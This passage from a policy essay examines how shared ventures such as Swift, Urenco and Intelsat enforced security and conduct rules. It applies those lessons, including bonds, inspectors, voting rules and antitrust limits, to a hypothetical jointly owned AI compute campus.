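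Swift's users pick their own assessors, so they can look for a lenient one, as AI developers apparently could under the White House pledge. Swift's overseers reported that assessors' work was inconsistent in quality. In 2023 Swift began certifying assessors, partly because customers had asked for a list they could trust.

A bank's trading partners can see its attestation once it is published. Swift argued early on that this openness was driving compliance because banks wanted to show one another that they were secure. This is plausible because a bank can limit its dealings with a partner that looks careless, but Swift gave no figures for how often banks did so. The pressure is also more private than what a nuclear operator faces when it gets a bad grade in front of other chief executives.

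Swift may also report a user to its national supervisor for failing to attest or to meet a mandatory control. A supervisor has far more power over a bank than Swift's staff do, but reporting helps only if the supervisor uses the information. The National Bank of Belgium found that supervisors with access to the attestations had used them less than the overseers expected. Swift had also struggled to identify the right authorities, because some countries have several.

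The same report gives these figures for the programme:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Customers with a valid attestation at the end of 2023 | 86% |
| Reported compliance with all mandatory controls at the end of 2023 | 84% |
| Users with an independent assessor, presumably among those that attested | 93% |
| Message traffic from users with an independently assessed attestation | 99% |

The first two figures had hardly changed since 2021. If the 86 percent applies to all of Swift's roughly 11,800 users, about 1,650 had no valid attestation. Swift evidently does not automatically disconnect users who miss the deadline.

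Given the 99 percent figure, most of the missing users probably send few messages, but such users can still create a large risk. Thieves who break into a small institution can order very large transfers if it has a lot of money on deposit elsewhere. Nearly three dozen messages from Bangladesh Bank put $951 million at risk, and they would have been a tiny share of traffic.

### Whether fraud fell

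Swift told its overseers that security incidents at its customers were declining. Since the beginning of 2021, according to the 2024 report, no customer had reported a fraudulent message being sent over the network. Between 2015 and 2018, by contrast, the North Korean group was attacking one bank after another.

It is harder to say how much of the change the programme caused. The run without reported fraud began before Swift made independent assessments compulsory in mid-2021, so compulsory assessments can't have started it. The record also covers users that had not attested, and thieves would probably have robbed at least a few of them if they were as badly protected as Bangladesh Bank had been. Perhaps many had installed the controls without attesting, or thieves had lost interest in this kind of theft.

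The thieves had other targets. Reuters reported in *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) that hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026, and that the theft was blamed on North Korea. That is more than 75 times what the thieves got from Bangladesh Bank. A group that can steal that much from an exchange has less reason to spend months inside a bank, whatever controls the bank has.

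Better security at banks may also have helped push thieves towards cryptocurrency, in which case the controls protected Swift's users without reducing theft overall. But the controls target the weaknesses thieves exploited in Bangladesh, so they probably contributed to the fall in reported fraud. Comparing fraud at similar banks that did and did not comply would be a stronger test, but it would need data from the programme's first years because Swift's users have reported no frauds since 2021.

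### Why the banks stayed

Swift's rules make it easy for a shareholder to leave. A shareholder that gives notice in the first half of the financial year leaves by the end of that year, and Swift repays its shares within four months. The board can also suspend or expel a shareholder that breaks the rules, as long as it gives written reasons. These exit terms are much looser than the ones that tie Kioxia and Sandisk to their factories, so they can't explain why the banks stayed together.

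The more likely explanation is that a bank outside the network would have trouble reaching the banks still on it, so each bank has little bargaining power with Swift. Swift could use its position to exploit its customers, but the biggest customers own it and none of them controls it alone. A bank therefore has less to fear from Swift than Anthropic has from SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic and also competes with it.

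Supervision gave banks a second reason to stay. If a bank left Swift to avoid the controls, its supervisor would still want to know how it planned to protect its payments. The banks may also have stayed because the rules cost them little and were useful. No large bank is publicly known to have tried to leave over the controls, so the programme alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered most.

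In April 2025 the Belgian parliament approved an act that gives the National Bank of Belgium enforceable powers over Swift from 2026, replacing some of the overseers' reliance on persuasion. Vincent Versluys, a colleague of Goret and de Guzman, gives several reasons for the change, including Swift's use of more off-the-shelf technology, its expansion into competitive services and a more tense political climate, but he does not cite a failure of the security programme.

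The act also ended the board of 25 shareholder representatives. According to Swift's *Position Specification*, a job advertisement for a new director, independent directors must now chair the committees on risk, audit and nominations. In October 2026 Swift announced a supervisory board with a chair, four independent directors and ten directors from shareholders, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*. Banks still hold most of the seats, but they now supervise Swift together with people who don't work for its owners.

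### Iranian and Russian banks, and rival networks

In March 2012, European Union sanctions forced Swift to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks, including the central bank. Many reconnected in 2016, after Iran's nuclear agreement with world powers took effect, but Swift suspended some of them again in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions. Russia had a seat on Swift's board and its banks owned shares, but in 2022 the EU still had Swift cut off seven Russian banks in March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest.

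The Iranian banks' return in 2016 suggests that they had found nothing as good. But sanctions also stopped many foreign banks from dealing with them, so their losses can't be attributed to losing Swift alone. Russia kept trading on a large scale after 2022, partly through banks that were still connected. Disconnection is a serious penalty, though a big economy with willing trading partners can survive it.

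It also gives governments a reason to build alternatives. Russia's central bank began developing its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians had discussed cutting the country off. By 2024, more than 500 organisations used it, most of them Russian. In 2015, China launched a system for clearing international yuan payments. It handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, over 40 percent more than in 2023, but it is only partly a rival to Swift because many of its participants still use Swift to send their instructions.

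Neither system has led banks in general to leave Swift, whose main messaging traffic grew by 4.5 percent in 2023, the year after the Russian disconnections. This supports the idea that banks stay because they have no comparable network, though that is becoming less true for banks in Russia and China.

Fear of sanctions drove those countries to build alternatives, and the security controls had little to do with it. But a bank that moves its payments to another network also escapes Swift's controls. A compute venture could have the same problem. If its members feared that a government might use the venture to cut them off for political reasons, they would keep spare capacity elsewhere, and the safety rule would weaken because they would depend less on the venture for computing.

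### What AI developers would lack

A bank needs Swift because other banks use it, whereas an AI developer's chips work just as well if no competitor trains on the same campus. A developer that left a compute venture would have to find other machines, which is hard during a shortage, but it could still reach its customers and partners.

Banks also don't compete to make their payment messages more capable. A bank won't lose customers by spending a few months separating its Swift computers from its office network, and its rivals have to do the same work. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases first. It may also have to keep paying billions of dollars a month for computers it can't use as planned, which is far more than an annual security assessment costs a bank.

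Banks were already used to inspections, and most have a supervisor that can fine them or take away their licence. Even with these advantages, about one in seven Swift customers had no valid security attestation at the end of 2023. In most countries, AI developers have no regulator with comparable powers.

The closest match to Swift's security rules in a compute venture would be a rule protecting model weights, which would need similar controls. The venture could make the rule a condition of using the machines, as Swift does with its network, so it would also cover tenants who own no share. A rule requiring outside tests before a large training run would be much harder to support this way, because it could delay a model.

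## Urenco and Intelsat, two ventures founded by treaty

The central banks that oversee Swift relied mainly on persuasion for decades, but governments can also write a venture's rules into a treaty before the business opens. They did this for Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, and for Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Both treaties limited what members could do outside the venture. Urenco's limits are still in force after more than fifty years. Intelsat's had weakened badly by the 1980s and ended when it became an ordinary company in 2001.

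### The Treaty of Almelo

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which split easily in a reactor, from the heavier ones. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, with more rounds of separation, material for a bomb. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with centrifuges by the late 1960s, and in March 1970 they agreed in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop them together.

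The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles the three countries to equal shares in the joint companies. None of them may enrich uranium commercially by centrifuge outside those companies. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies and makes every decision unanimously. The companies need the committee's approval to change their owners, choose sites for major plants or export equipment and know-how, and they must carry out its orders.

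Governments hold the vetoes over Urenco, unlike those on North and South's imaginary campus, and governments have less to gain from a looser rule than a company would. But the British and Dutch governments also own shares in Urenco, so the vetoes are not fully separate from ownership.

Each government protects the shared secrets with its own security measures, which must meet a minimum standard all three agreed on. A government that has reason to suspect a leak must report it without delay. The three governments also promise not to help any state without nuclear weapons get them, and not to let the joint companies make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

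Any of the three countries could leave after ten years by giving a year's notice, but the articles on secrecy, weapons and inspections would stay in force until the countries agreed on replacements. A safety rule with a clause like this would remain in force if its venture broke up. No country has left, so the clause is untested.

### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm called FDO. FDO belonged to a contractor for Urenco's Dutch partner, according to a Simon & Schuster book extract.

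The three governments had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see centrifuge designs, but nobody asked them about Khan. *Part 1* (2021), a researcher's summary of a British government file on the affair, gives two slightly different explanations. In one passage, Khan had permission to see only low-level Urenco documents and received secret ones because of a misunderstanding. In another, he was cleared for secret work, but a security officer had not informed the Joint Committee and later had to retire because of this.

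Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. Germany had put its pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE, so a lapse at a Dutch contractor exposed German technology too. Khan took documents home to translate with his wife and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. He lost his centrifuge work in 1975 after raising suspicions, returned to Pakistan, and kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) reports that secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran used the stolen technology.

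The British file gives only one government's view of another's failure. The Dutch government's inquiry could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained some through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. A Dutch court later sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for writing two letters that asked a former colleague for technical details. An appeal court overturned the sentence on a technicality, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

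The agreed minimum standard failed because each government applied it on its own territory and the others could do little to check. The Joint Committee could ask a country's security agency for reports, but the treaty's security annex gave the committee no inspectors of its own. All three countries' secrets therefore depended on vetting at one Dutch contractor.

The duty to report leaks didn't work either. The Joint Committee discussed Khan in June 1979, about four years after he had left the project, according to the UK parliamentary record (Hansard, 1979). When an MP asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, why the Dutch had taken so long to tell Britain, she replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials there had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). On a shared AI campus, a partner whose contractor had copied a rival's model weights might likewise fail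 to recognise the theft, or might be too embarrassed to report it.

### What changed after the theft

In 1979 the three governments said that Urenco would review its security, including its use of subcontractors, and that they would then consider stronger joint rules. Leaks continued in the 1980s, when Iraqi agents obtained Urenco technology with help from engineers who had worked for a German contractor. By the mid-1990s at the latest, the three countries had a common system for protecting data, backed by their police and counter-intelligence services, according to Hibbs and Rengifo.

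Later arrangements restricted even the owners' access to the technology. In the 2000s Urenco moved its centrifuge know-how into the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with a French competitor, Areva (now Orano). ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, and both owners use them to enrich uranium for customers around the world. The plants are "black boxes", meaning the firms running them can't see the technology inside, with small exceptions such as some design information for safety regulators.

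The Treaty of Cardiff brought France into this system in 2005. A committee of the four governments makes sure that ETC's owners receive only the secrets they need to run their plants safely. Separate treaties with the United States, in 1992 and 2011, covered Urenco's plant in New Mexico and a plant that Areva planned to build.

ETC is a useful precedent for a compute venture because it gives two competitors the same critical technology without letting either one study it. The operator of a shared campus could similarly run the machines without being able to read another developer's weights. But adding partners by treaty is slow. Dutch politicians debated the Cardiff treaty for two years, and an AI developer would be reluctant to wait that long for computing capacity.

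### Owners who could not sell

By 2013 all of Urenco's owners were willing to sell. The British government wanted to sell its third to reduce the national debt. The German utilities RWE and E.ON shared another third and had wanted to sell for more than a decade. They needed an enrichment business even less after Germany decided to abandon nuclear power. Any change of ownership needed the agreement of all the shareholders and the German government, according to the UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*.

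The Dutch government, which owned the remaining third, was the most cautious. It had preferred to keep the existing owners, but in May 2013 it announced that it would sell if the partners could protect non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel (*Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco*, 2013). It wanted the three governments to be able to approve new shareholders, take away their votes, dismiss directors and veto later sales. Representatives of the other owners and potential buyers warned that few investors would accept such terms.

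The British plan stalled for a second time after a member of parliament from the Dutch governing coalition said she saw no reason to sell, according to City A.M.'s *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again*. The three one-third stakes still had the same owners in November 2026. By then the German government reportedly planned to buy the utilities' stake, and its draft budget included a new €4 billion item for stakes in energy companies, according to a news agency report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE. The government had not confirmed the plan.

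Urenco has done well despite its reluctant owners. Its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports an order book of €27.3 billion, and the company runs plants in four countries.

Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would carry little risk, because governments protect the technology whoever owns the shares. If they were right, the Dutch conditions burdened the other owners heavily and added little safety. But the Netherlands had already seen the harm a lapse could do, and pressure from new private owners might have weakened the governments' control. A compute venture with equally strict consent rights would probably have trouble attracting investors, who would worry about being unable to sell.

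### The British request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain, one of its founding governments, had asked it to help restore the production of reactor fuel for defence, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make it for bombs but does not mention submarines.

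The Panel doubts that Urenco's partners would approve making submarine fuel at its existing British plant. It considers a separate military plant more likely, using centrifuges from ETC. The treaty doesn't rule this out, because it restricts only commercial enrichment outside the venture. The other governments could still block the supply of centrifuges through the votes they control or influence at ETC. The Dutch government appears unlikely to try, since it told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain had reserved this possibility when the venture began.

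Wyputta (2026), in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, writes that Urenco is losing its purely civilian character. The original ban remains in force, but it covers less than many people assumed. A rule for a compute venture could have the same weakness if it named only the misuse that worried its drafters. For instance, a ban on giving model weights to foreign governments would not stop a developer from giving them to its own government.

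### Votes and rivals at Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the US government wanted a worldwide satellite network as a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. By 1969 its network covered every inhabited continent.

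Intelsat's members paid for its satellites and received votes based on how much they were expected to use them, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes because it made the most international telephone calls. Fourteen types of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

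The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced its power.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Members' regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

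Under the new agreement, a member that wanted to use another satellite system for international public services had to consult Intelsat first. This was meant to avoid "significant economic harm" to the shared network, which needed enough traffic to pay for its satellites. Intelsat's assembly, where each country had one vote, then made a non-binding recommendation, so a member could go ahead even if the assembly objected.

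In the 1980s Intelsat faced competition from regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab countries' Arabsat. Many of the countries judging a proposed system used or planned similar systems themselves, so they probably had little desire to set a strict precedent.

In 1984 the United States, Intelsat's largest member, began to support competitors when President Reagan decided that private American satellite systems were in the national interest. At first the government kept these systems out of the public telephone network, Intelsat's main business, but it lifted those limits during the 1990s. In that decade Intelsat also lost much of its telephone traffic to undersea fibre-optic cables, which the duty to consult had never covered.

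Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support a shared network. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. Intelsat privatised in July 2001.

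### Why Urenco's rules lasted longer

Urenco and Intelsat asked their members for different kinds of restraint. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands all wanted to keep centrifuges away from new nuclear powers, so each benefited when the others kept the technology secret. Intelsat's members had less reason to protect the venture, because a country that used a cheaper rival satellite kept the savings but shared the harm to Intelsat with all the other members.

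This doesn't fully explain Urenco, because the Treaty of Almelo also contains a commercial restriction much like Intelsat's. None of the three countries is known to have started a competing centrifuge business. One likely reason is that it would be hard, since ETC holds the technology, much of it is secret, and exporting it requires consent. By contrast, a country that wanted its own communications satellite could buy one from a manufacturer and pay someone to launch it.

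The rules also differed in legal force. Any one of Urenco's three governments can block a change of owner or an export. Intelsat eventually had more than a hundred members, and its assembly could only advise them. National secrecy laws and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also support Urenco's rules. In Intelsat's case, the United States, its most powerful member, eventually worked against its protection from competition.

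Intelsat's duty to consult is a warning for a compute venture that plans to enforce safety by being the only place to train models, even though the duty was never a safety rule and its decline brought customers lower prices. If members can buy good chips elsewhere, they can escape the venture's safety rules along with its prices. A rule protecting model weights would be closer to Urenco's secrecy rules, while compulsory testing would be closer to Intelsat's duty to consult.

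### Proposals for an Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically important mental work. People who discuss such projects more often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better match in some ways because companies will mainly use AGI commercially, as they did satellites.

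Its main argument is political. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it gained from sharing one, and weighted votes let it keep most of the control while giving its allies a real say. In developing AGI, the United States also depends on allies for essential technology, such as chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Intelsat shows that a small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest issues for later. Its founders signed their first agreements only two years after Congress created COMSAT.

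A joint project might also influence what gets built. The US government used Intelsat to promote satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These needed simpler ground stations and served poor countries better than the system AT&T was planning. Forethought suggests that an AI project could similarly favour safe and useful applications.

Forethought acknowledges that the comparison has limits. AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, so governments might refuse to share it, and private companies already lead its development. The paper does not claim that a joint project is desirable or settle how members would enforce their commitments. It concentrates on Intelsat's early years, which suits a paper about founding a project, but most of the evidence about whether members keep to the rules once they have alternatives comes from the later years.

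MacAskill developed the idea in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), which he describes as unfinished work that he doesn't plan to continue. In his version, a small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and divide control over the computers and model weights. He hopes that a temporary monopoly would give the project time to slow down and make its models safe, and that shared control would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

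Intelsat offers some support for a temporary monopoly, because it had hardly any competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. But nobody had a worldwide satellite network when it began, whereas several companies already train frontier models. Governments would have to make those companies stop or bring them into the project, which would require much stronger powers than a duty to consult.

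If a simple majority could change the project's safety rules, the United States could repeal them alone with 52 percent of the vote. A supermajority requirement like early Intelsat's would prevent that, but it would also let a group of allies block a stricter rule that the United States wanted.

A commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. The Khan affair supports this worry, because more partners meant more contractors and more places where security could fail. AI might be even harder to contain. Pakistan needed years and many specialised parts to turn the stolen designs into working centrifuges, but someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips. But companies working alone can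 also have their weights stolen, so the comparison depends on whether a joint project would protect them better.

Governments could instead leave AGI development to companies, encourage investors from many countries to buy shares, and impose stricter rules on how the companies are run. This might be quicker than negotiating a treaty, which matters if AGI arrives soon. But Urenco's failed sale suggests that governments may want to control who owns a dangerous technology, and that investors may not want to buy shares on those terms.

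## How a safety rule could be written into a compute venture

Contracts and export licences take less time to agree than a treaty, and both have already set security terms for AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They are the closest existing model for a compute venture, though none was written for rival frontier developers that jointly own a site.

### Security terms in the UAE chip deals

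In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi whose ties to Chinese suppliers had worried American officials. The two companies also signed what they called a binding assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They have not published the text. According to press reports at the time, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, check who its customers were, and stop Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train models.

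Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. If it won, it could pursue G42's assets in many countries without going through the UAE's courts. This remedy is stronger than any known in the AI leases and ventures in the United States. But Microsoft would have to bring the case, and it would lose money by punishing a breach because it owns part of G42 and sells cloud services through it.

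The US government can also enforce conditions, because American chips need an export licence to reach the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the details of those requirements either. It can revoke a licence or refuse the next one, and breaking a licence's terms can lead to fines and criminal charges.

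Chips that have already arrived are hard to take back, so much of the government's power comes from its ability to withhold the next shipment. A compute venture could copy this by delivering new machines in batches and requiring a partner to pass an inspection before each one. The threat of withholding machines would weaken once a partner had all it wanted, but chips go out of date quickly enough that the partner would soon want more.

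### Voting on changes to the rule

Suppose a third developer, East, joins North and South on their imaginary campus, and each partner independently backs a proposal for stricter tests with probability 0.8. If the proposal needs a unanimous vote, it passes with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If it needs only two votes out of three, it passes about 90 percent of the time.

The same veto also blocks attempts to weaken the rule. If each of the three partners would support a looser rule with probability 0.3, it would pass less than 3 percent of the time under unanimity and almost 22 percent of the time under a two-thirds vote. The partners could therefore require two votes to tighten the rule and three to loosen it. These percentages assume that the partners vote independently, which is unlikely. A competitor's new model could make all three want to drop the tests in the same week, and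 then no voting threshold would help. Giving an outsider, such as an insurer or a regulator, a vote on loosening would be a better safeguard.

If safety rules are easy to tighten, some partners could use them against another. North and South, for example, could vote for a test that only East's next model would have to take. To guard against this, the agreement could require any new rule to apply equally to all partners, and let East ask an outside expert to confirm that the rule has a safety purpose. The agreement would also have to specify who decides whether a change is stricter or looser, since replacing one test with another could be either.

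### An operator that can suspend, and inspectors that can look

At the Macondo well, BP's partners received daily reports but could not order BP to stop. A compute venture could avoid this problem by hiring a separate operator with the power to suspend a partner's access to computing capacity. The venture would appoint and pay the operator's staff, so that their careers did not depend on any one developer.

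The operator would need penalties short of a complete shutdown. It might block new training runs for a late test report, reduce a partner's capacity if the report still didn't arrive, and cut the partner off entirely only for a serious breach. A suspended partner should have a quick appeal to an outside panel, perhaps within ten days, but remain suspended in the meantime. The other partners should not get the idle machines, because they would then profit from every accusation. The suspended partner would have to keep paying its share of the fixed costs, as Sandisk pays for factory capacity it doesn't use.

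Judging whether a model is dangerous takes specialists, so the partners could hire outside inspectors on a multi-year contract. They could pay the inspectors from the venture's common budget and prevent any single partner from dismissing them. Cancelling an inspection should require every partner's approval.

These powers belong in both the shareholders' agreement and every contract for using the machines, so that they also bind tenants and later owners.

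### How large a bond would have to be

A partner could also deposit money or a bank guarantee, which it would forfeit if it broke the rule. The following calculation uses hypothetical figures.

Suppose North would gain $2 billion by skipping the tests and releasing a model early. Inspectors would catch it with probability 0.5. The venture would then expel it, which would cost it $1.5 billion in lost capacity, and keep its bond, B. North keeps the $2 billion either way. In billions of dollars, it has no financial reason to cheat if

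2 ≤ 0.5(B + 1.5).

The bond must therefore be at least $2.5 billion. Better inspection brings the figure down quickly.

| Chance of catching a breach | Smallest bond that deters it |
|---|---|
| 30% | $5.17 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion |
| 70% | $1.36 billion |
| 90% | $0.72 billion |
| 100% | $0.5 billion |

Expulsion alone would not deter North even if the inspectors caught every breach, because North gains more from cheating than it loses in capacity. A bond of $2.5 billion is large but not absurd for a frontier developer, since Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX more than that each month. The size of the bond depends heavily on the gain from cheating, though. If releasing first were worth $10 billion and the inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching a breach, the bond would have to be $18.5 billion.

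Inspectors can also find a breach where there was none, so even an honest partner risks losing its bond and capacity, which makes honesty less attractive. If this happens 5 percent of the time, then at 50 percent detection the bond has to rise to about $2.94 billion, and an honest North would lose $222 million on average through false findings. At 90 percent detection, the bond would be about $0.85 billion and the average loss $118 million. The partners would probably do better to spend money on good inspectors and an appeal panel than to keep raising the bond.

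A court might also refuse to enforce the bond. American courts generally won't uphold a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the harm the other side could expect from a breach. Skipped tests mostly endanger people outside the venture, so South and East might struggle to show that North's breach could cost them $2.5 billion. A court would be more likely to enforce the bond if the agreement set out how an accident could hurt them, for instance by closing the campus or making them liable.

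### Leaving without breaking the rule

Now suppose North uses its notice period to rent machines elsewhere, then leaves lawfully at a total cost of $0.2 billion. It gets its bond back, skips the tests at the new site and comes out $1.8 billion ahead. That gain is the same whatever the size of the bond, so a larger bond wouldn't deter North. Any safety bond attached to SpaceX's original leases would have had this weakness, because either side could end them on 90 days' notice.

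The venture could keep the bond of any partner that leaves. Leaving would then cost $0.2 billion plus the bond, so a bond of $1.8 billion would be enough to stop North. But this would also punish a partner that left for an honest reason, and the others could mistreat a partner, knowing it would lose its bond if it left.

A fairer arrangement would make the testing duty outlast exit, say for two years, and hold the bond for the same period. North would lose the money only if it skipped the tests. The bond would have to be larger than before, because expulsion no longer frightens a partner that has already gone. With a 50 percent chance of detection, North would stay honest if

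2 ≤ 0.2 + 0.5B,

which requires at least $3.6 billion. At 90 percent detection, $2 billion would do. The inspectors would also need access to North's new site, and its new landlord might not want them there. The Treaty of Almelo keeps Urenco's secrecy rules in force after a country leaves, but governments can inspect and prosecute on their own territory in a way that a venture's former partners can't.

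### Deadlocks and sales

A common deadlock clause lets one partner name a price at which the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell its own. This encourages a fair offer when both can afford to buy. If South is short of cash, North can name a low price and expect South to sell. A safety dispute should not trigger such a clause, or a rich partner could provoke a dispute to get the whole campus.

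Safety disputes could instead go to an expert who must decide by a short deadline, with the existing rule staying in force until then. If the dispute is about an urgent repair to the defences, the operator should be able to make the repair before the partners agree on who pays. Mantecon and colleagues found that option clauses were associated with better performance only when one partner had control, which is another reason not to rely on these clauses to settle disputes between equal partners.

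The agreement could require anyone buying a stake to sign the safety rule and post its own bond before receiving the stake or any access. It could let the other partners refuse a buyer only on stated security grounds, which an arbitrator would check. That would make it harder for a partner to use an objection to win concessions, as Western Digital may have done when it objected to Toshiba's sale and came away with a share in a new factory. The agreement could also require a partner expelled for a breach to sell its stake at a discount. The value of the discount should go to a fund for inspections, because the other owners would gain from finding a breach if they received it.

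### When rivals may agree on limits

Competitors that agree on safety limits also have to worry about competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing an agreement's benefits to competition with its harms.

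A limit that would be illegal by itself can get the more lenient treatment if it supports a genuine joint business. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained the test in guidelines from 2000, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes. The limit had to be "reasonably related to the integration and reasonably necessary" to achieve the venture's benefits for competition. The table applies this test to possible rules for a compute venture. No court is known to have ruled on any of them.

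| Rule | Likely view |
|---|---|
| Encrypt model weights and control access on the shared campus | Supports the venture, since rivals would hesitate to share a building without it |
| Test a model before a large run on the shared machines | Defensible, particularly if partners remain free to train elsewhere |
| Test every model, including those trained elsewhere or after leaving | Much harder to defend, because it limits work that doesn't use the venture |
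| Pause all partners' training when one partner's model fails a test | Close to an agreement to restrict output |

A duty that continues after a partner leaves the venture closes the gap in the bond calculation, but it is also one of the terms a court is most likely to see as a restriction on competition. A short time limit would reduce that risk, as would applying the duty only to models the partner had begun developing on the shared machines.

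Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a coordinated pause possibly the most useful safety measure, but warns that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. His longer paper compares four versions that other researchers had proposed. A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement, and pausing because a law requires it is also safe. A contract between rivals to pause is the riskiest version. In the fourth, each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a dangerous result, even in a competitor's model. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a reasonable argument that a court should apply the rule of reason.

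Winning that argument might not be enough, because the rule of reason counts benefits to competition, and fewer accidents may not qualify. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision. In that 1978 case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures, and the Court refused to consider the argument. The partners in a compute venture should therefore be ready to show that a rule helps them offer something they couldn't offer without it. This is easy to show for a rule on weight security. For a rule on testing, they might make the plausible but untested argument that no developer would share a campus that one partner's accident could close.

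### American guidance in 2026

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and have been slow to replace them. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain, and later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November, most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption for AI safety agreements, but many still wanted the agencies to explain how existing law applies.

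Commenters disagreed about safe harbours, which are conditions under which the agencies would presume an agreement lawful. The old guidelines had one for partners with no more than 20 percent of the market between them. ICLE, a law and economics centre, wanted it restored, with a 25 percent limit for research. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for one specifically for AI safety and security. The American Antitrust Institute wanted no safe harbours at all. A safe harbour based on market share would do little for the largest developers, because any two would probably exceed the limit, but it might protect a campus shared by small ones.

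Existing law offers some help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the ventures notify the government, the act also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. However, it excludes agreements that restrict the partners' marketing or distribution, and Felstead doubts that it covers pauses. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and say in a letter whether it intends to challenge it. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate about exemptions suggests.

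Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these routes are too formal and slow for researchers who discover an urgent danger. This objection is much weaker for a compute venture, which needs a detailed contract anyway and takes years to build. Its founders could ask for a review before ordering chips. However, a favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could take a different view.

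### The exemption that Congress is considering

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would exempt two kinds of cooperation on listed dangers, including stolen models, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies could share information and assistance, including hardware. They could also agree to delay or limit training and release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the limit would go.

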